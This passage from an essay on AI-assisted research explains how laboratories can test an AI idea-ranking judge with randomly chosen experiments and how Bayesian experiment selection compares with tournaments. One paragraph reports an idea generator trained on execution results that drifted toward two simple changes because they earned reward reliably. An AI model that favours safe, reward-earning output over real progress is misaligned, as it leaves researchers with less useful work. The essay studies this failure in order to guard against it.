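Few laboratories can stop their regular work to run a 242-test trial, but a laboratory can run the tests gradually. One that runs 20 tests a year could reserve four for ideas drawn at random from outside its shortlist. If 30% of top-rated ideas work and 15% of random ones do, the laboratory would expect 5.4 successes a year instead of 6.

If a laboratory tests 80 top-rated and 20 random ideas over five years, the difference in success rates will have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, too wide to confirm a true difference of 15. Pooling results from five such laboratories would reduce the margin to about 8 points. This assumes that the ranking stays equally good throughout, which is unlikely if the laboratories keep changing models.

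*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* gives another reason for such a reserve, which is that research facilities should keep some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their programme. A random draw will sometimes include one, but a laboratory that wants them regularly should choose some deliberately and leave those out of the random group.

A laboratory can also use the results to improve the judge, provided it first uses them to test the existing one. For example, it could freeze its spring ranking, run the tests, score the ranking against the results, and only then add the results to the judge's prompt. The revised judge then ranks the autumn pool, and only the autumn tests count as evidence about it. If the autumn pool contains a close relative of a drug that worked in spring, the judge will probably recognise it. This is useful, but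 the laboratory should report such cases separately because they don't show that the judge can assess an unfamiliar drug.

The randomly chosen ideas are particularly valuable because they can include good ideas that the judge ranked low. If the judge is trained only on results from ideas it ranked highly, its training data will contain no evidence of those mistakes.

Feedback from real results also has risks. When Si and colleagues trained an idea generator on execution results, the average result improved but the best one did not. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end. Both changes ran reliably, so they earned rewards safely. A judge trained on pass or fail could learn the same bias, which is another reason to record novelty and the size of each effect.

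### Choosing experiments by what they would reveal

Some critics think tournaments measure the wrong thing. Murphy objects that Co-Scientist has "no explicit posterior over mechanisms, no likelihood, and no experiment-design step". It doesn't estimate how probable each explanation is, how probable a given result would be if the explanation were true, or which experiment would best distinguish between the explanations. He makes much the same criticism of Robin. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, adds that tournaments use the most computing of the methods it compares but bring in no new kind of evidence, since they amplify whatever the judge rewards.

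The alternative is Bayesian experiment selection, which assigns each explanation a probability, selects the experiment that should change those probabilities most, and updates them after the result. King's robot Adam worked this way on yeast genes in the 2000s.

Suppose the wheat group gives A (faster respiration) a probability of 40%, B (shorter grain filling) 30%, D (a disturbed clock) 20% and C (a root fungus) 10%, and assumes that one of them is the main cause. It could run either of two experiments:

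- Measure respiration. Warm plants respire faster whatever is cutting the yield, so the group expects a rise with a probability of 95% if A is the cause and 85% if it isn't. A rise would lift A only from 40% to 43%.
- Measure the leaf pores at night. The group expects them to open at the wrong hours with a probability of 90% if D is the cause and 20% if it isn't. If they do, D rises from 20% to 53%, and if they don't, it falls to 3%.

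The usual measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty. One bit is the gain from settling a question with two equally likely answers. The expected gain is about 0.02 bits for the respiration experiment and about 0.25 bits for the leaf-pore experiment. The group should therefore run the leaf-pore experiment first, even though A is twice as probable as D. Neither experiment's value can be calculated from the ideas' ratings.

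Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, compared ways of choosing experiments in simulations with five possible explanations, ten experiments and a budget of four. The benefit depended on how well the system could predict each experiment's result:

| Predictions of the results | Right explanation found, random experiments | Right explanation found, chosen for information |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 96% | 100% |
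| Moderately wrong | 75% | 94% |
| Very wrong | 50% | 65% |

In another test, the most promising experiment was often not the most informative. The program trained small models on images of digits and had to work out which of six planted explanations applied. After a single experiment, it found the right one 62% of the time when it chose the experiment with the highest expected accuracy, and 89% of the time when it chose the experiment on which the explanations disagreed most, a shortcut for information gain.

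The main obstacle is getting the predictions. Murphy's system requires explanations written as programs that assign probabilities to results, and a page about root fungi doesn't include those probabilities. A language model could estimate them, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work. In a biology task, a model that chose experiments by its own stated beliefs got more information from each one. But if a confident write-up can sway a model's verdict in a match, it can probably sway the model's probabilities too.

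The true cause may also be missing from the list. The probabilities then concentrate on whichever explanation is least wrong, and King warns against reading that as proof that it is right. The method also does not always help. In one of Murphy's tests, experiments chosen for information were no better than random ones at finding hidden signal sources. A version that also tried to determine the sources' positions kept measuring around one suspected source, and its results were unstable and worse than those from random experiments. Even an informative experiment can settle a question that few people care about.

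Murphy regards the two approaches as complementary. A tournament could reduce 200 explanations of the wheat problem to ten, and the plant scientists could then write down what each predicts and choose the experiment that best separates them. They would still need a starting probability for each explanation. Elo ratings don't provide these, because an idea's 64% chance of winning a match doesn't indicate how likely it is to be true. The scientists could estimate them roughly from a record of tested ideas. If 12 of 40 past ideas from the top tenth of the ranking turned out to be right, 30% is a reasonable starting probability for a new idea ranked there.
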